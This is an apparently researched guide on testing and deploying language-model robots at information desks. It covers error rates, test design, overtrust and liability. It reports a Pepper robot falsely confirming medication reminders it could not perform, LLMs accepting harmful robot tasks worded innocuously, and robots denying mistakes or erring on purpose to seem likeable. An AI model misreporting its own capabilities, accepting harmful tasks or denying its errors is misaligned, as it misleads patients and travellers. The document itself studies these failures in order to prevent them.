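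A feed can also lag. If the robot's copy updates every ten minutes, it will show the old gate for an average of five minutes after each change. If 12 travellers an hour ask about each affected flight, an average of one per change will get the wrong gate. With 20 gate changes a day, that makes 20 wrong answers. Updating every 30 seconds would cut this to about one a day.

### The trial at Broca Hospital

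Broca Hospital in Paris has a day unit for older people, who often wait there for hours between appointments. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, 2025) tested the wheeled humanoid ARI with patients from May to December 2023, before and after a language model was added to its software.

Each patient had one session with the robot, with a researcher in the room. The patients knew the robot could help with directions, appointments and entertainment, but they could ask it anything they liked. Ten patients used an older system that relied mainly on rules and stored replies. Another 18 used a version built on Vicuna-13B, a language model that ran on servers the project controlled. Two researchers classified the robot's errors from video. They defined an exchange as starting when a patient spoke and ending when the robot replied or failed to reply.

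| Measure | Before: 10 patients, 36 exchanges | After: 18 patients, 94 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges without an error | 27.8% | 70.2% |
| Successful exchanges | 25.0% | 74.5% |
| Robot failed to understand | 47.2% | 17.0% |
| Inappropriate reply | 36.1% | 14.9% |
| Unfinished reply | 0% | 14.9% |
| Technical error | 11.1% | 11.7% |
| Acceptability, out of 30 | 12.8 | 20.8 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 40.0 | 60.4 |

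An exchange could contain more than one error, and some exchanges succeeded despite an error. The robot improved a great deal, but a quarter of exchanges still failed. It also began to leave some replies unfinished. When asked where the toilets were, it might say that they were on the left "as you come out of" and then stop. An operator who upgrades a robot therefore has to check for new kinds of error as well as the old ones.

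The language model was one of several changes the team made between the two waves. Blavette mentions a better transcript display and more efficient vision software, and Alameda-Pineda and colleagues report tuning of the speech recognition. Better speech recognition could account for much of the fall in comprehension failures, so the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the language model.

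The two waves also involved different people, who may have asked different questions. The second group scored slightly lower on a standard cognitive test (25.3 out of 30, against 28.0 for the first), so better cognition is unlikely to explain its better results.

Alameda-Pineda and colleagues analysed a larger group of 63 patients and companions from the same project. Acceptability rose again, from 15.5 to 20.8. Usability rose from 47.9 to 57.0, but the increase was not statistically significant. The two analyses cover overlapping months at the same hospital and probably share many participants, so they are not independent evidence.

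Blavette's team recruited 41 people but excluded 13 from the analysis because they refused to engage with the robot, withdrew their consent to filming or had sessions with technical malfunctions. An operator would want to count a malfunction that ends a conversation as a failure, so the published success rate may be too high.

The robot also stood still in a quiet room. The European Commission's *Robo-companion* attributes this to data protection, while Alameda-Pineda and colleagues say the ethics approval kept it out of the main waiting room so that patients who did not want to use it would not feel unwelcome. Either way, the figures do not show how it would have performed in a busy lobby.

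The 94 exchanges came from 18 people, about five each, so they may not be independent observations. Someone with a soft voice may have trouble every time, so five exchanges with one person give less information than one exchange with each of five people. The equivalent number of independent observations can be estimated by dividing the number of exchanges by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of exchanges per person and r measures how alike one person's exchanges are.

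If we assume r is 0.3, the 94 exchanges after the upgrade carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the 36 before it about as much as 20. The 95 percent ranges for the success rate are then roughly 61 to 88 percent after the upgrade and 6 to 44 percent before it. The improvement is too large to dismiss as chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

Blavette's 74.5 percent success rate does not measure accuracy. The paper defines success in one place as a relevant and coherent reply that addresses the request, and in another as the patient obtaining the requested information. Neither definition requires anyone to check the answer against the facts. In a video that the European Commission describes, ARI tells a patient that office 253 is on the second floor of Building B. The reply would be relevant and coherent even if the office were on the third floor. The coders may still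 have noticed some false answers.

Much more capable models have replaced Vicuna-13B, so a robot bought today should understand more questions and write better replies. The trial's error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often it will make mistakes. But a newer model will not by itself fix a badly placed microphone or an outdated floor plan.

### Newer trials with the public

More recent trials used stronger models in busier places, but their teams focused on other measures. In May and June 2025, Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano placed an android head called Kim in a tourist office, a building authority and a library in Stuttgart (*A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head*, 2026). It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and could look up information in documents for each site, such as opening hours, building laws or the location of book categories.

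The 49 people who filled in questionnaires had spoken to Kim in 16 languages and in Swabian, a German dialect. Ten of them mentioned slow replies. The team asked in the questionnaires how useful and easy to use people found the robot, but did not report how many of its answers were correct.

At the Osaka Expo, ERICA also used GPT-4.1 and had 513 interactions. Lala and colleagues describe its replies as coherent and relevant, but give no error rate for the Expo.

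*Next-Gen Museum Guides* (2025) reports numerous breakdowns with a museum robot that had trouble understanding visitors and the context of their questions. Some visitors expected it to perform like ChatGPT. People who use a good chatbot at home may well expect the same of an airport robot, even though the robot has to deal with noise and crowds that don't affect typing into a phone.

These trials suggest that newer robots can hold a conversation in public, but they do not show how many of an operator's own visitors would get a correct answer, so the operator has to measure that itself.

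### A test before opening

The best test questions come from the information desk's record of what visitors ask, provided staff wrote them down in the visitors' own words, including the vague and muddled ones. The tester draws questions at random, so that common ones come up as often as visitors ask them. Staff should write the correct answers before they hear the robot's, because a fluent reply can sway the person grading it.

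A test for a medium-sized airport or hospital could look like this:

| Part of the test | Number | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from the desk | 300 | Give the correct answer |
| Questions about facts that have just changed | 30 | Give the new answer |
| Questions about places that do not exist | 30 | Say that it cannot find them |
| Symptoms, security, private details of staff or patients | 40 | Decline and send the visitor to the right person |
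| Two people talking to each other nearby | 20 | Stay silent until someone addresses it |

Test speakers should include native speakers of each language the robot offers, people with strong regional or foreign accents, older people, and children whose parents have given permission. Some should speak quietly, and in a hospital some should wear masks. One patient at Broca wondered whether the robot had trouble understanding because of a mask. Each language needs a complete test, from spoken question to spoken reply, because speech software may recognise a language that the robot's voice cannot pronounce well.

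Testers should ask at least half the questions during the busiest hours. Playing recorded noise in an empty hall is a weaker substitute because it leaves out visitors who speak softly or turn away, as some did at the Osaka Expo.

To test whether the robot keeps up with changed facts, a tester asks it for a flight's gate, has a colleague change the gate in a test copy of the database, and asks again after one minute and after five. The tester then disconnects the feed. The robot should stop giving gate numbers and direct people to the departure board. If it keeps giving the last gate it received, airport staff may not notice a feed failure until travellers complain.

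The tester should ask follow-up questions in some conversations, since the supermarket robot failed only when the customer asked the obvious next question. For example, someone who has learned which floor a clinic is on may ask whether there is a lift. The tester should also repeat a few questions several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

Desk staff can sort the answers into correct, incomplete, unanswered and wrong, and mark any wrong answer that could cause serious harm. In a hospital, a nurse should grade every answer that involves health. For each failure, a reviewer compares the transcript, the retrieved record and the spoken reply. If the transcript is wrong, the microphone or speech recogniser is at fault. If the transcript is right but the record is out of date, the database is at fault. If both are right, the language model is probably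 at fault, unless the voice software garbled or cut off the reply.

Two people should grade the same 50 answers separately. If they often disagree, they need clearer grading rules before anyone relies on the score. The operator can also ask its desk staff some of the same questions and compare the results, since staff make mistakes too.

### What a perfect score proves

Even if the robot answers all 300 ordinary questions correctly, its true error rate may be above zero, because a robot that rarely makes mistakes can answer 300 questions correctly by luck.

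If the robot gets a proportion p of questions wrong, the probability of no errors in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the highest error rate still plausible after a perfect score is the one that would give a perfect score only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three.

If a robot answers 300 test questions without an error, the upper limit on its error rate is 3/300, or 1 percent. A robot that answers 1,000 questions a day could therefore pass this test and still give ten wrong answers a day. To lower the limit to one wrong answer a day, it would have to answer 3,000 test questions without an error.

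The limit rises quickly once errors appear:

| Errors in 300 questions | Error rate in the test | Plausible upper limit | Wrong answers in 1,000 a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 16 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 26 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% | 56 |

These limits hold only if the questions are independent and resemble those that visitors will ask. Thirty questions in ten wordings each are not 300 independent questions, because one wrong database entry would make the robot answer all ten versions of a question incorrectly.

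A robot with a low overall error rate can also be unreliable on questions where a mistake is dangerous. If only 15 of the 300 questions concern the way to the emergency department, the robot could answer all 15 correctly and still have a true error rate of about 18 percent on that route. A hospital should therefore include many more questions about the route than its share of ordinary enquiries would suggest. It could also decide in advance to delay the opening if the robot answers even one of them wrongly.

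Developers will want to see the questions the robot got wrong so that they can fix the errors. Those questions can then show whether the fix worked, but they no longer give a fair estimate of the error rate. The operator should keep another set of questions that the supplier has never seen and test the robot on it after every major change to the model, prompt or database. Between these tests, staff could grade 50 recent answers a week, if the site's privacy rules allow it to keep transcripts that long.

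### Safeguards and their limits

**Approved sources.** A language model needs to guess less when it is given passages from documents that the site has checked. However, the search may find the wrong passage, and the model may add something that the passage does not contain. Telling the model not to invent facts is not enough either. The team with the public transport robot tried this, but they had brought in the model to answer questions nobody had foreseen, and they concluded that they would never finish correcting new problems.

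For common questions, the robot can read out a stored answer that staff have already approved. This was also quicker for the robot receptionist in *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026), which took 3.14 seconds on average to reply from a stored list, compared with 4.58 seconds when a language model wrote the answer from retrieved information. The software can still match a question to the wrong stored answer, and somebody has to keep the list up to date.

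**Live data.** The software can insert gate numbers and departure times from the airport's system into a fixed sentence, so that the language model never generates them. It can also decline to answer if the data are more than a minute or two old. The robot will still give the wrong gate if it mishears the destination, which is another reason for its reply to include the destination and flight number.

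Blair and colleagues recommend a tablet that shows a transcript of what the robot has heard. A traveller who asked about gate 34 and sees "gate 24" can correct the mistake before walking anywhere. At Broca, one patient pointed to the transcript and said that the robot had understood but was not answering. A transcript doesn't show whether the robot's answer is correct, and it doesn't help people who can't read the screen.

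In Stuttgart, visitors used a button to switch the microphone on before speaking and off afterwards, because Heisler and colleagues expected background noise to trigger an open microphone too often. Switching it off also signals the end of the question, but the method works only if people notice the button.

The operator has to count refusals as well as wrong answers, because a robot that declines every question makes no factual errors. Suppose a robot answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and 50 wrongly. A stricter setting makes it decline 150 questions, including 35 that it would have got wrong. Wrong answers fall to 15, but 115 people who would have received a correct answer now have to ask someone else. The stricter setting may be worth using for flight information but not for directions to a café.

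Refusals can also be too broad. A hospital robot that declines every question about illness might refuse to say where the cancer clinic is. The test should therefore include harmless questions that contain medical words.

The robot can hand a question over to a person by calling a remote employee or sending the visitor to the desk. Ideally, the employee can see the question, so the visitor does not have to repeat it. The public transport team eventually had a person type the answers to unexpected questions, which avoided invented details but caused long delays. If nobody is available to take over, as may happen at night, the robot has to say so instead of promising help.

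None of these measures removes every wrong answer, and some visitors will act on those that remain. Visitors' complaints don't reliably reveal these errors. Even when the robot at Broca plainly failed to understand, some patients blamed themselves, and one asked, "Am I speaking loud enough?"

### Unequal treatment

A robot can have a low overall error rate and still serve some groups badly. If it answers 97 percent of native speakers' questions correctly but only 80 percent of those from people with a foreign accent, an airport where most visitors are native speakers may hardly notice the gap. The grader should compare results by language, accent and age group, using the same questions for each. With 50 questions per group, only large gaps can be distinguished from chance.

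Language models can also respond differently to people because of who they are. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024; published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025) examined this using written prompts and no physical robots. One prompt described a robot meeting a person with a particular nationality, religion or disability and asked the model to complete a sentence about the robot's facial expression.

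These completions came from two models, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Mistral 7B v0.1. Mistral's most probable expression for Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Iraqi people was disgust. GPT-3.5's output was sadness for blind and paralysed people, and it also predicted that an autistic person would prefer the robot to keep far away.

In another task, GPT-3.5 had to choose which of two guests a hotel robot should help first. It strongly favoured disabled guests, which may be reasonable if they need help with their luggage. It also tended to favour British, American and Australian guests over those of other nationalities, which is much harder to defend. Its choices also changed with the wording of a label, as it favoured White guests over "African-American" ones but "Black" guests over White ones.

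In a separate safety test, Azeem and colleagues asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to judge 31 harmful robot tasks. Microsoft's Copilot rated one of them acceptable, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 eight, and HuggingChat with Llama 2 ten. All four accepted a task that involved taking away people's mobility aids without permission. The researchers ran each prompt once per condition and considered a single failure enough to call a system unsafe.

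*Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), a press release from King's College London, describes such robots as currently unsafe for general-purpose use. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence in one respect, because the models tested were already about two years old or more. Newer models may do much better or may fail in other ways, and the old scores don't show which. The study is more useful as a guide to what an operator should test.

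A talking robot without usable arms cannot take away someone's wheelchair, but it can still treat people unequally through its expression, how close it stands and whom it serves first. The simplest precaution is to keep visitors' nationality, religion and disability out of the model's prompt unless they ask for help that depends on that information, such as a step-free route. Fixed rules can then control the robot's distance and the order of service, and its default expression can be neutral or friendly for everyone.

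Azeem and colleagues also found that models often rejected a harmful task when the prompt named the crime but accepted a plain description of the same act. Two of the chatbots rejected "sexual predation" but accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. The test should therefore include questions that sound innocent but that the robot must refuse. A visitor who asks which exit a named nurse uses after her shift may be a friend or a stalker, and the robot cannot tell which.

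## Limiting harm when people believe a wrong answer

A wrong answer harms someone only if they believe it, act on it and discover the mistake too late to correct it. Operators can reduce the harm at each of these points, even if they cannot make the robot more accurate.

Suppose the flight to Oslo moves from gate 24 to gate 31 at 14:20. A traveller asks the robot at 14:25, hears "gate 24" and walks there in ten minutes. The sign shows another flight, so she spends a minute finding a departure board and 12 more walking to gate 31, where she arrives at 14:48. If the gate closes at 14:55, she has lost time but still catches her flight. A traveller who gets the same answer at 14:35 arrives at 14:58 and misses it.

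Wrong advice about fasting can harm patients. If the robot tells patients to fast when they don't need to, most will just be hungry, but those who take insulin could develop dangerously low blood sugar. If it tells a patient that they can eat breakfast before a general anaesthetic, food from the stomach could get into the lungs. Staff normally ask patients about their last meal, so the procedure is usually postponed if the patient answers accurately.

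| | Old gate number | Wrong advice about fasting |
|---|---|---|
| What could raise doubts | Departure boards, airline app | Appointment letter, if the patient has it |
| When the person finds out | On reaching the gate | When a nurse asks, perhaps the next day |
| What recovery takes | A walk, if there is time | A new appointment, or medical treatment |
| Where to intervene | Show the flight and the time of the last update | Give no advice, send the patient to staff |

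Suppose a robot gives ten wrong gate numbers a day. If 80 percent of travellers believe it, 75 percent of those walk off without checking a board, and 5 percent of those have too little time left to reach the right gate, the robot causes 10 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.3 missed flights a day, or nine a month. Getting half of the travellers who don't check to look at a board would prevent as many missed flights as halving the error rate. In practice, the extra checking would probably prevent fewer, because people in a hurry are the least likely to check and have the least time to correct a mistake.

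### The robot that promised reminders

A robot can also give wrong answers about what it can do. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024), in *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, tested commercial software for elderly care on a Pepper robot. The software sent users' words to ChatGPT, and Pepper spoke the replies. Pepper told the testers it could set medication reminders, but it could not.

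| What the testers did | Completed runs | Robot confirmed a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly for a reminder | 154 | 154 |
| Followed a script that began with a question such as "Who are you?" | 28 | 28 |
| Explored freely, playing a care home resident | 36 | 28 |

The robot brought up medication reminders unprompted in 26 of the scripted runs. In the free conversations it did so only three times, but it strongly hinted at such a function in 15 others. In all 28 free conversations that ended with a reminder, it also agreed to remind the user to take ibuprofen together with torasemide, a diuretic, without warning that the two drugs can interact dangerously.

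Ranisch and Haltaufderheide use the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between deception about the outside world and deception about the robot's own capacities. Neither requires an intention to deceive. A language model can write "I will remind you in two hours" because that is a natural reply to the request, even if no program stores the time or makes the robot speak later.

A missing reminder is harder to catch than a wrong gate number. A sign at the gate will contradict the robot, but nothing alerts a patient who is relying on the robot to remind them. A nurse who hears that the robot handles reminders may also stop checking. Giving the model better information about the building won't help, because the error isn't about the building.

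The four testers followed a research plan, so the study does not show how many patients would have missed a dose. It covered one product, in German. In earlier tests of ChatGPT itself, the models declined the request in English but accepted it in German, and a few days later the paid version no longer made the mistake. This inconsistency is one more reason to test each language separately and retest after updates.

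An airport robot might tell a passenger "I have called a wheelchair for you" or "I will tell the gate you are coming" when it can do neither. The software can prevent this by blocking such statements until the system that handles the request has confirmed it. A tester can ask for ten services the robot does not provide and count how many requests it accepts.

### Following a robot that has just failed

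The best-known evidence that people rely too much on robots comes from a staged fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot entered the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down.

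In the main experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, each volunteer was in a conference room with the door closed when researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. A robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway through which the volunteer had entered. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly.

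All 26 people followed the robot, but that is too few to show that everyone would. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, up to about 11 percent of people might refuse. Among people who have seen the robot fail, up to about 21 percent might refuse, because only 13 of the 26 had seen it fail.

The volunteers also had some reason to follow the robot, since the smoke was in the hallway they had used and an emergency robot might know a safer way out. In a smaller test, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. According to Gizmodo Australia, two of the six participants squeezed past a couch into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit.

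The robot's label may have mattered as much as its behaviour. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' concern that participants "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" despite its errors. An "Ask me anything" sign could have a similar effect in a hospital lobby.

Simulations give quite different results. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual emergency in which either one robot led participants to an exit or a series of stationary robots guided them from one to the next. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way.

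| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led them | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | Under 12% | 3% |

Wagner, who also worked on the staged fire, writes that physical tests of his group's simulation findings have had mixed results. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that nearly 70 people had taken part in newer physical experiments with an unannounced alarm, but its finding that most people follow the crowd comes from simulation.

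Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) suggest in *The Development of Overtrust* that the difference may arise because real danger makes people more dependent on the robot and more willing to share responsibility with it. Another possible explanation is that someone at a computer has little to do except judge the robot. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. The low figures for pointing robots are not very reassuring for an information desk, because a traveller who walks up to a robot has already decided to ask it.

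### When people object

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had participants meet a home robot that worked either correctly or with obvious faults, and then had it make unusual requests. The faults lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but made little difference to whether they complied. Compliance depended on the request, particularly on whether its effects could be undone.

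*Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a student replication at Carnegie Mellon University by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, reports that one of the requests was to pour orange juice into a potted plant. Participants in the replication hesitated over throwing away a full bottle of soap. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but the sample was too small for this to support or undermine the original result.

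People also object when they know the right answer. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes a scavenger hunt in which participants had to find seven objects to win $20. Everyone found at least seven, but the humanoid robot Robovie told them they had found only five. Most argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating.

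Visitors to an airport or hospital have few of the reasons to hesitate that participants had. They ask because they do not know the answer, and walking to a gate or skipping breakfast seems easy to undo.

A person's companions may not catch a robot's wrong answer. Harvard SEAS's *Automaton we trust* describes a field trial with 108 people at Harvard, in which a robot asked passers-by to let it into locked student dormitories. People on their own let it in 19 percent of the time, and groups let it in 71 percent of the time. Letting a robot through a door is different from believing its directions, but the result is a reason not to assume that a family will be more careful than someone travelling alone.

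A robot that is usually right can make people less careful over time. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat. Each day they could go on an excursion or make a dull trip to check that the feeding had worked. As the robot kept succeeding, participants trusted it more and checked less often. In the fourth week it failed on three consecutive days, and the imaginary cat died if the participant did not check.

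This is more of a danger for a patient who comes every week, or for a receptionist who has heard the robot give hundreds of correct answers, than for a traveller who uses it once. Once staff stop listening to the robot, they will no longer catch its mistakes.

Asking people how much they trust a robot is a poor substitute for watching what they do. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested automated advice, though not from robots, and found that participants followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time and wrong advice 68 percent. Stated trust had a correlation of 0.45 with compliance, so it accounted for only about 20 percent of the variance in compliance (0.45² ≈ 0.20).

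### Wrong travel advice on a screen

Two experiments used text from ChatGPT, without robots, to study the kind of advice a tourist might ask a robot for. In *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026) showed 1,004 students at a Spanish university screenshots of a three-day plan for Barcelona. About half also read a note pointing out that the plan paired a concert hall with a park that was not nearby, included a restaurant that did not exist, and suggested a bad route.

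Students who were told about the errors still rated the plan's accuracy at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the other group. Knowing about the errors had no significant direct effect on students' intention to follow the plan, but it lowered that intention indirectly by reducing their trust in ChatGPT.

In the other experiment, 241 students also read a message about how a trip planned with ChatGPT had turned out. Their intention to follow the advice averaged 4.9 out of 7 after a good outcome and 3.3 after a bad one, such as finding the restaurant closed. Rejón-Guardia and colleagues conclude that errors weaken this intention most when people see bad consequences. The bad outcomes clearly mattered, but the evidence that outcomes and errors reinforce each other is weaker than they suggest. They call one interaction between the two significant with a p-value of 0.183, well above the usual limit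 of 0.05.

The larger experiment can't show whether people notice hallucinations, because the researchers pointed them out. Both experiments measured intentions. Planning an imaginary holiday also leaves plenty of time to look things up, whereas a traveller in front of a robot has less time and may not have seen anyone else harmed by its mistakes. For an operator, the most useful finding is that knowing about errors did not by itself deter people from taking the advice.

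### Whether a face makes people too trusting

Many researchers worry that a humanlike robot seems more capable than it is. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites work in which politeness, facial features and speech tended to increase trust, and Ullrich and colleagues mention a proposal to avoid humanlike features for this reason. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which participants could start by taking a visible brick of the highest possible value. When a humanoid robot indicated a hidden brick instead, they took the hidden one about 30 percent of the time. The researchers attribute this to excessive trust but acknowledge that some participants may just have been kind to the robot.

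A humanlike manner does not seem to preserve people's trust in a robot once they see it make a serious mistake. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes a study in which older adults liked a robot that behaved warmly, but trusted it less after it made an error with medication. The people who argued with Robovie were also dealing with a talking humanoid. A face could in theory help people notice a robot's limits, for instance by looking puzzled when the robot has not understood, and a voice makes it easy to ask again.

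People may find a robot's mistakes charming. *Designing with Fallibility* (Muravyov and Cila, 2026) cites research in which deliberate errors made a robot more likeable. Kannan and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants rated a robot more highly when some of its gestures were wrong, even though they did worse at their task. A robot's charm does not make visitors safer if they laugh at its mistake and then follow its directions anyway.

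The evidence against giving robots faces is also incomplete. Everyone in the staged fire followed the robot, even though it looked little like a person, with lit-up white arms for pointing. A robot's apparent job may matter more than its face. In the scripted conversations, the Pepper that promised reminders always introduced itself as a friendly, supportive robot in a caring role.

None of these experiments compared how people in a public building respond to the same wrong directions from a face, a voice and a plain screen, so an operator who likes a friendly face has no strong reason to remove it. But the robot shouldn't wear a white coat, call itself a carer or look confident when the software has found no record. A robot that looks puzzled when it fails to hear, but not when it lacks information, could mislead people further.

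### Helping people doubt the answer

General warnings are the cheapest precaution and probably one of the weakest. In the staged fire, people followed the robot even after hearing that it had broken down. In the cat-feeding experiment, demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little or only temporary effect compared with people's own experience. A notice saying "This robot can make mistakes" is similar second-hand information. Rejón-Guardia and colleagues recommend disclaimers but did not test any.

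A specific limit, stated when it matters, should work better. If the robot says "I can't set reminders, please ask a nurse", the patient knows what to do next. The robot also has to detect when a limit applies. At Broca Hospital, the robot gave its invented instruction to fast when visitors said they were hungry, so a filter that looks for the word "fasting" would have missed it. A safer fixed reply would give directions to the café and tell anyone with a test or procedure to ask the desk before eating or drinking.

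Showing the source and time of a fact gives people something to check, but none of these studies tested such a display on a robot. The scavenger hunt offers some support for the idea because it suggests that people object when they have information of their own.

Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that a robot's explanations made people in a simulation more likely to follow it against the movement of a crowd. A language model can write a plausible reason for a wrong gate as easily as for the right one. The software should therefore copy the source and time directly from the record, and leave the line blank if there is no record.

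Printed directions mainly help people who might forget the answer, like the participants who went back to Pepper's tablet to read the next steps of their route. People can also compare the printout with signs along the way or show it to an employee. However, a printed mistake stays wrong after the database has been corrected. A slip with a gate number should therefore show when it was printed and include a reminder to check a departure board before setting off. For fasting, the hospital should print only the clinic's own instructions, after staff have confirmed which procedure the patient is having.

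### Admitting mistakes

The most detailed evidence on robot apologies comes from an online simulation in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015). A virtual robot guided people to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or go to a marked one about as far away.

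Without any apology, 71 percent followed the robot that had gone directly and 24 percent followed the one that had taken the detour. The researchers then tried several messages after a detour:

| What the robot's speech bubble said | When | More people followed than with no apology? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry for taking so long | On arrival | No significant increase |
| A promise to do better next time | On arrival | No significant increase |
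| Sorry for taking so long | During the emergency | Yes |
| A promise to do better this time | During the emergency | Yes |
| "This exit is closer" | During the emergency | Yes |

Robinette and colleagues conclude that a robot should wait to address a mistake until the person next has to decide whether to trust it. The evidence is stronger for promises than for apologies, because the effects of early and late apologies did not differ significantly. The analysis covered 319 people and left out the 29 percent of otherwise valid participants who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. In a noisy terminal, even more people might miss an apology.

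For an operator, the problem with this advice is that it aims to win back trust, and a promise does not make the robot more accurate. The supposedly closer exit was about the same distance away, and nobody tried to check. If a robot regains trust while the fault remains, people may believe its next mistake.

The robot should correct a wrong answer at once, for example by saying, "I said gate 24. The flight now leaves from gate 31." It should not wait for the next decision when the traveller is about to walk off. If the robot does not know the right answer, it should say so and send her to a board or the desk. Muravyov and Cila list denial among the trust repair strategies that researchers have studied, along with apologies, justifications and promises. Denying a real mistake in a hospital would be indefensible, even if it helped restore trust. Robots at information desks should also not make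 deliberate mistakes to seem likeable, an idea whose ethical risks Muravyov and Cila discuss.

A correction is useful only if it reaches the person who received the wrong answer. By the time the database is corrected, a traveller may be at the far end of the terminal. If she scanned a code to open the route on her phone, that page can update to show the correct route. If the mistake could affect someone's health, hospital staff may have to find the patient, which they can do only if the robot's log shows when it gave the answer and somebody reads the log in time.

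### A desk close enough to use

A staffed desk can help people recover from mistakes that these measures don't prevent. Rejón-Guardia and colleagues recommend that staff check high-stakes AI answers before customers see them, but did not test this, and in a busy lobby it would make the robot too slow for ordinary questions. It would be more practical for the robot to answer questions about cafés on its own and send questions about eating before a procedure to the desk.

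People are less likely to check the robot's answer at the desk if it is far away. A visitor can walk 15 metres in about 12 seconds, but 200 metres takes nearly three minutes each way, and few people with a flight to catch will spend that long confirming an answer that sounded right. The robot should refer people to the desk without waiting for a complaint, since some of the patients at Broca blamed themselves when the robot there failed to understand them. When the desk is closed, the robot needs to connect people by phone to someone on duty or cover fewer topics.

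During a fire alarm, a greeter robot should not give its own directions. Wagner argues that nobody should deploy an evacuation robot until its developer has shown it will do no harm, and a robot bought to answer questions about gates usually won't have passed such a test. The operator can connect the robot to the building's alarm so that it stops chatting, stays out of the way and shows one approved message telling people to follow the exit signs and the staff.

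## Settling who is responsible when a robot misleads someone

No court seems to have ruled yet on a social robot that gave a visitor wrong information. The closest ruling is about a chatbot on an airline's website. It sets out what a misled person has to prove, and several of those points are harder to prove when the information came from a robot in a terminal.

### The airline that had to answer for its chatbot

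Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought one ticket to Toronto and another back, and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy ruled out applications after travel, as explained on a page linked in the chatbot's reply.

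British Columbia's small-claims tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the misled person has to prove five things:

| What the person must prove | What the tribunal found | Against an airport's robot |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care | Moffatt was the airline's customer | Open to argument, since the traveller paid the airline |
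| An untrue or misleading statement | Moffatt had a screenshot | The traveller usually has no record |
| Carelessness | The airline did not take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate | Depends on how the airport tested the robot and updated its data |
| Reasonable reliance | Customers need not check one part of a website against another | Harder, with departure boards nearby |
| A resulting loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the full fare | Only if the right answer would have got the traveller there in time |

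Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms could have protected it.

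The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. It seems to have added up the ticket prices wrongly. The tickets cost 794.98 and 845.38 dollars, a total of 1,640.36, but the tribunal used 1,630.36, so the damages should apparently have been ten dollars higher.

The tribunal's main point, that a business is responsible for the answers a machine gives its customers, applies to robots as well as websites. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers this a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It does not bind other courts, and Moffatt had no lawyer. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision does not address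 whether a language model's unpredictability affects the business's responsibility.

### Later rulings

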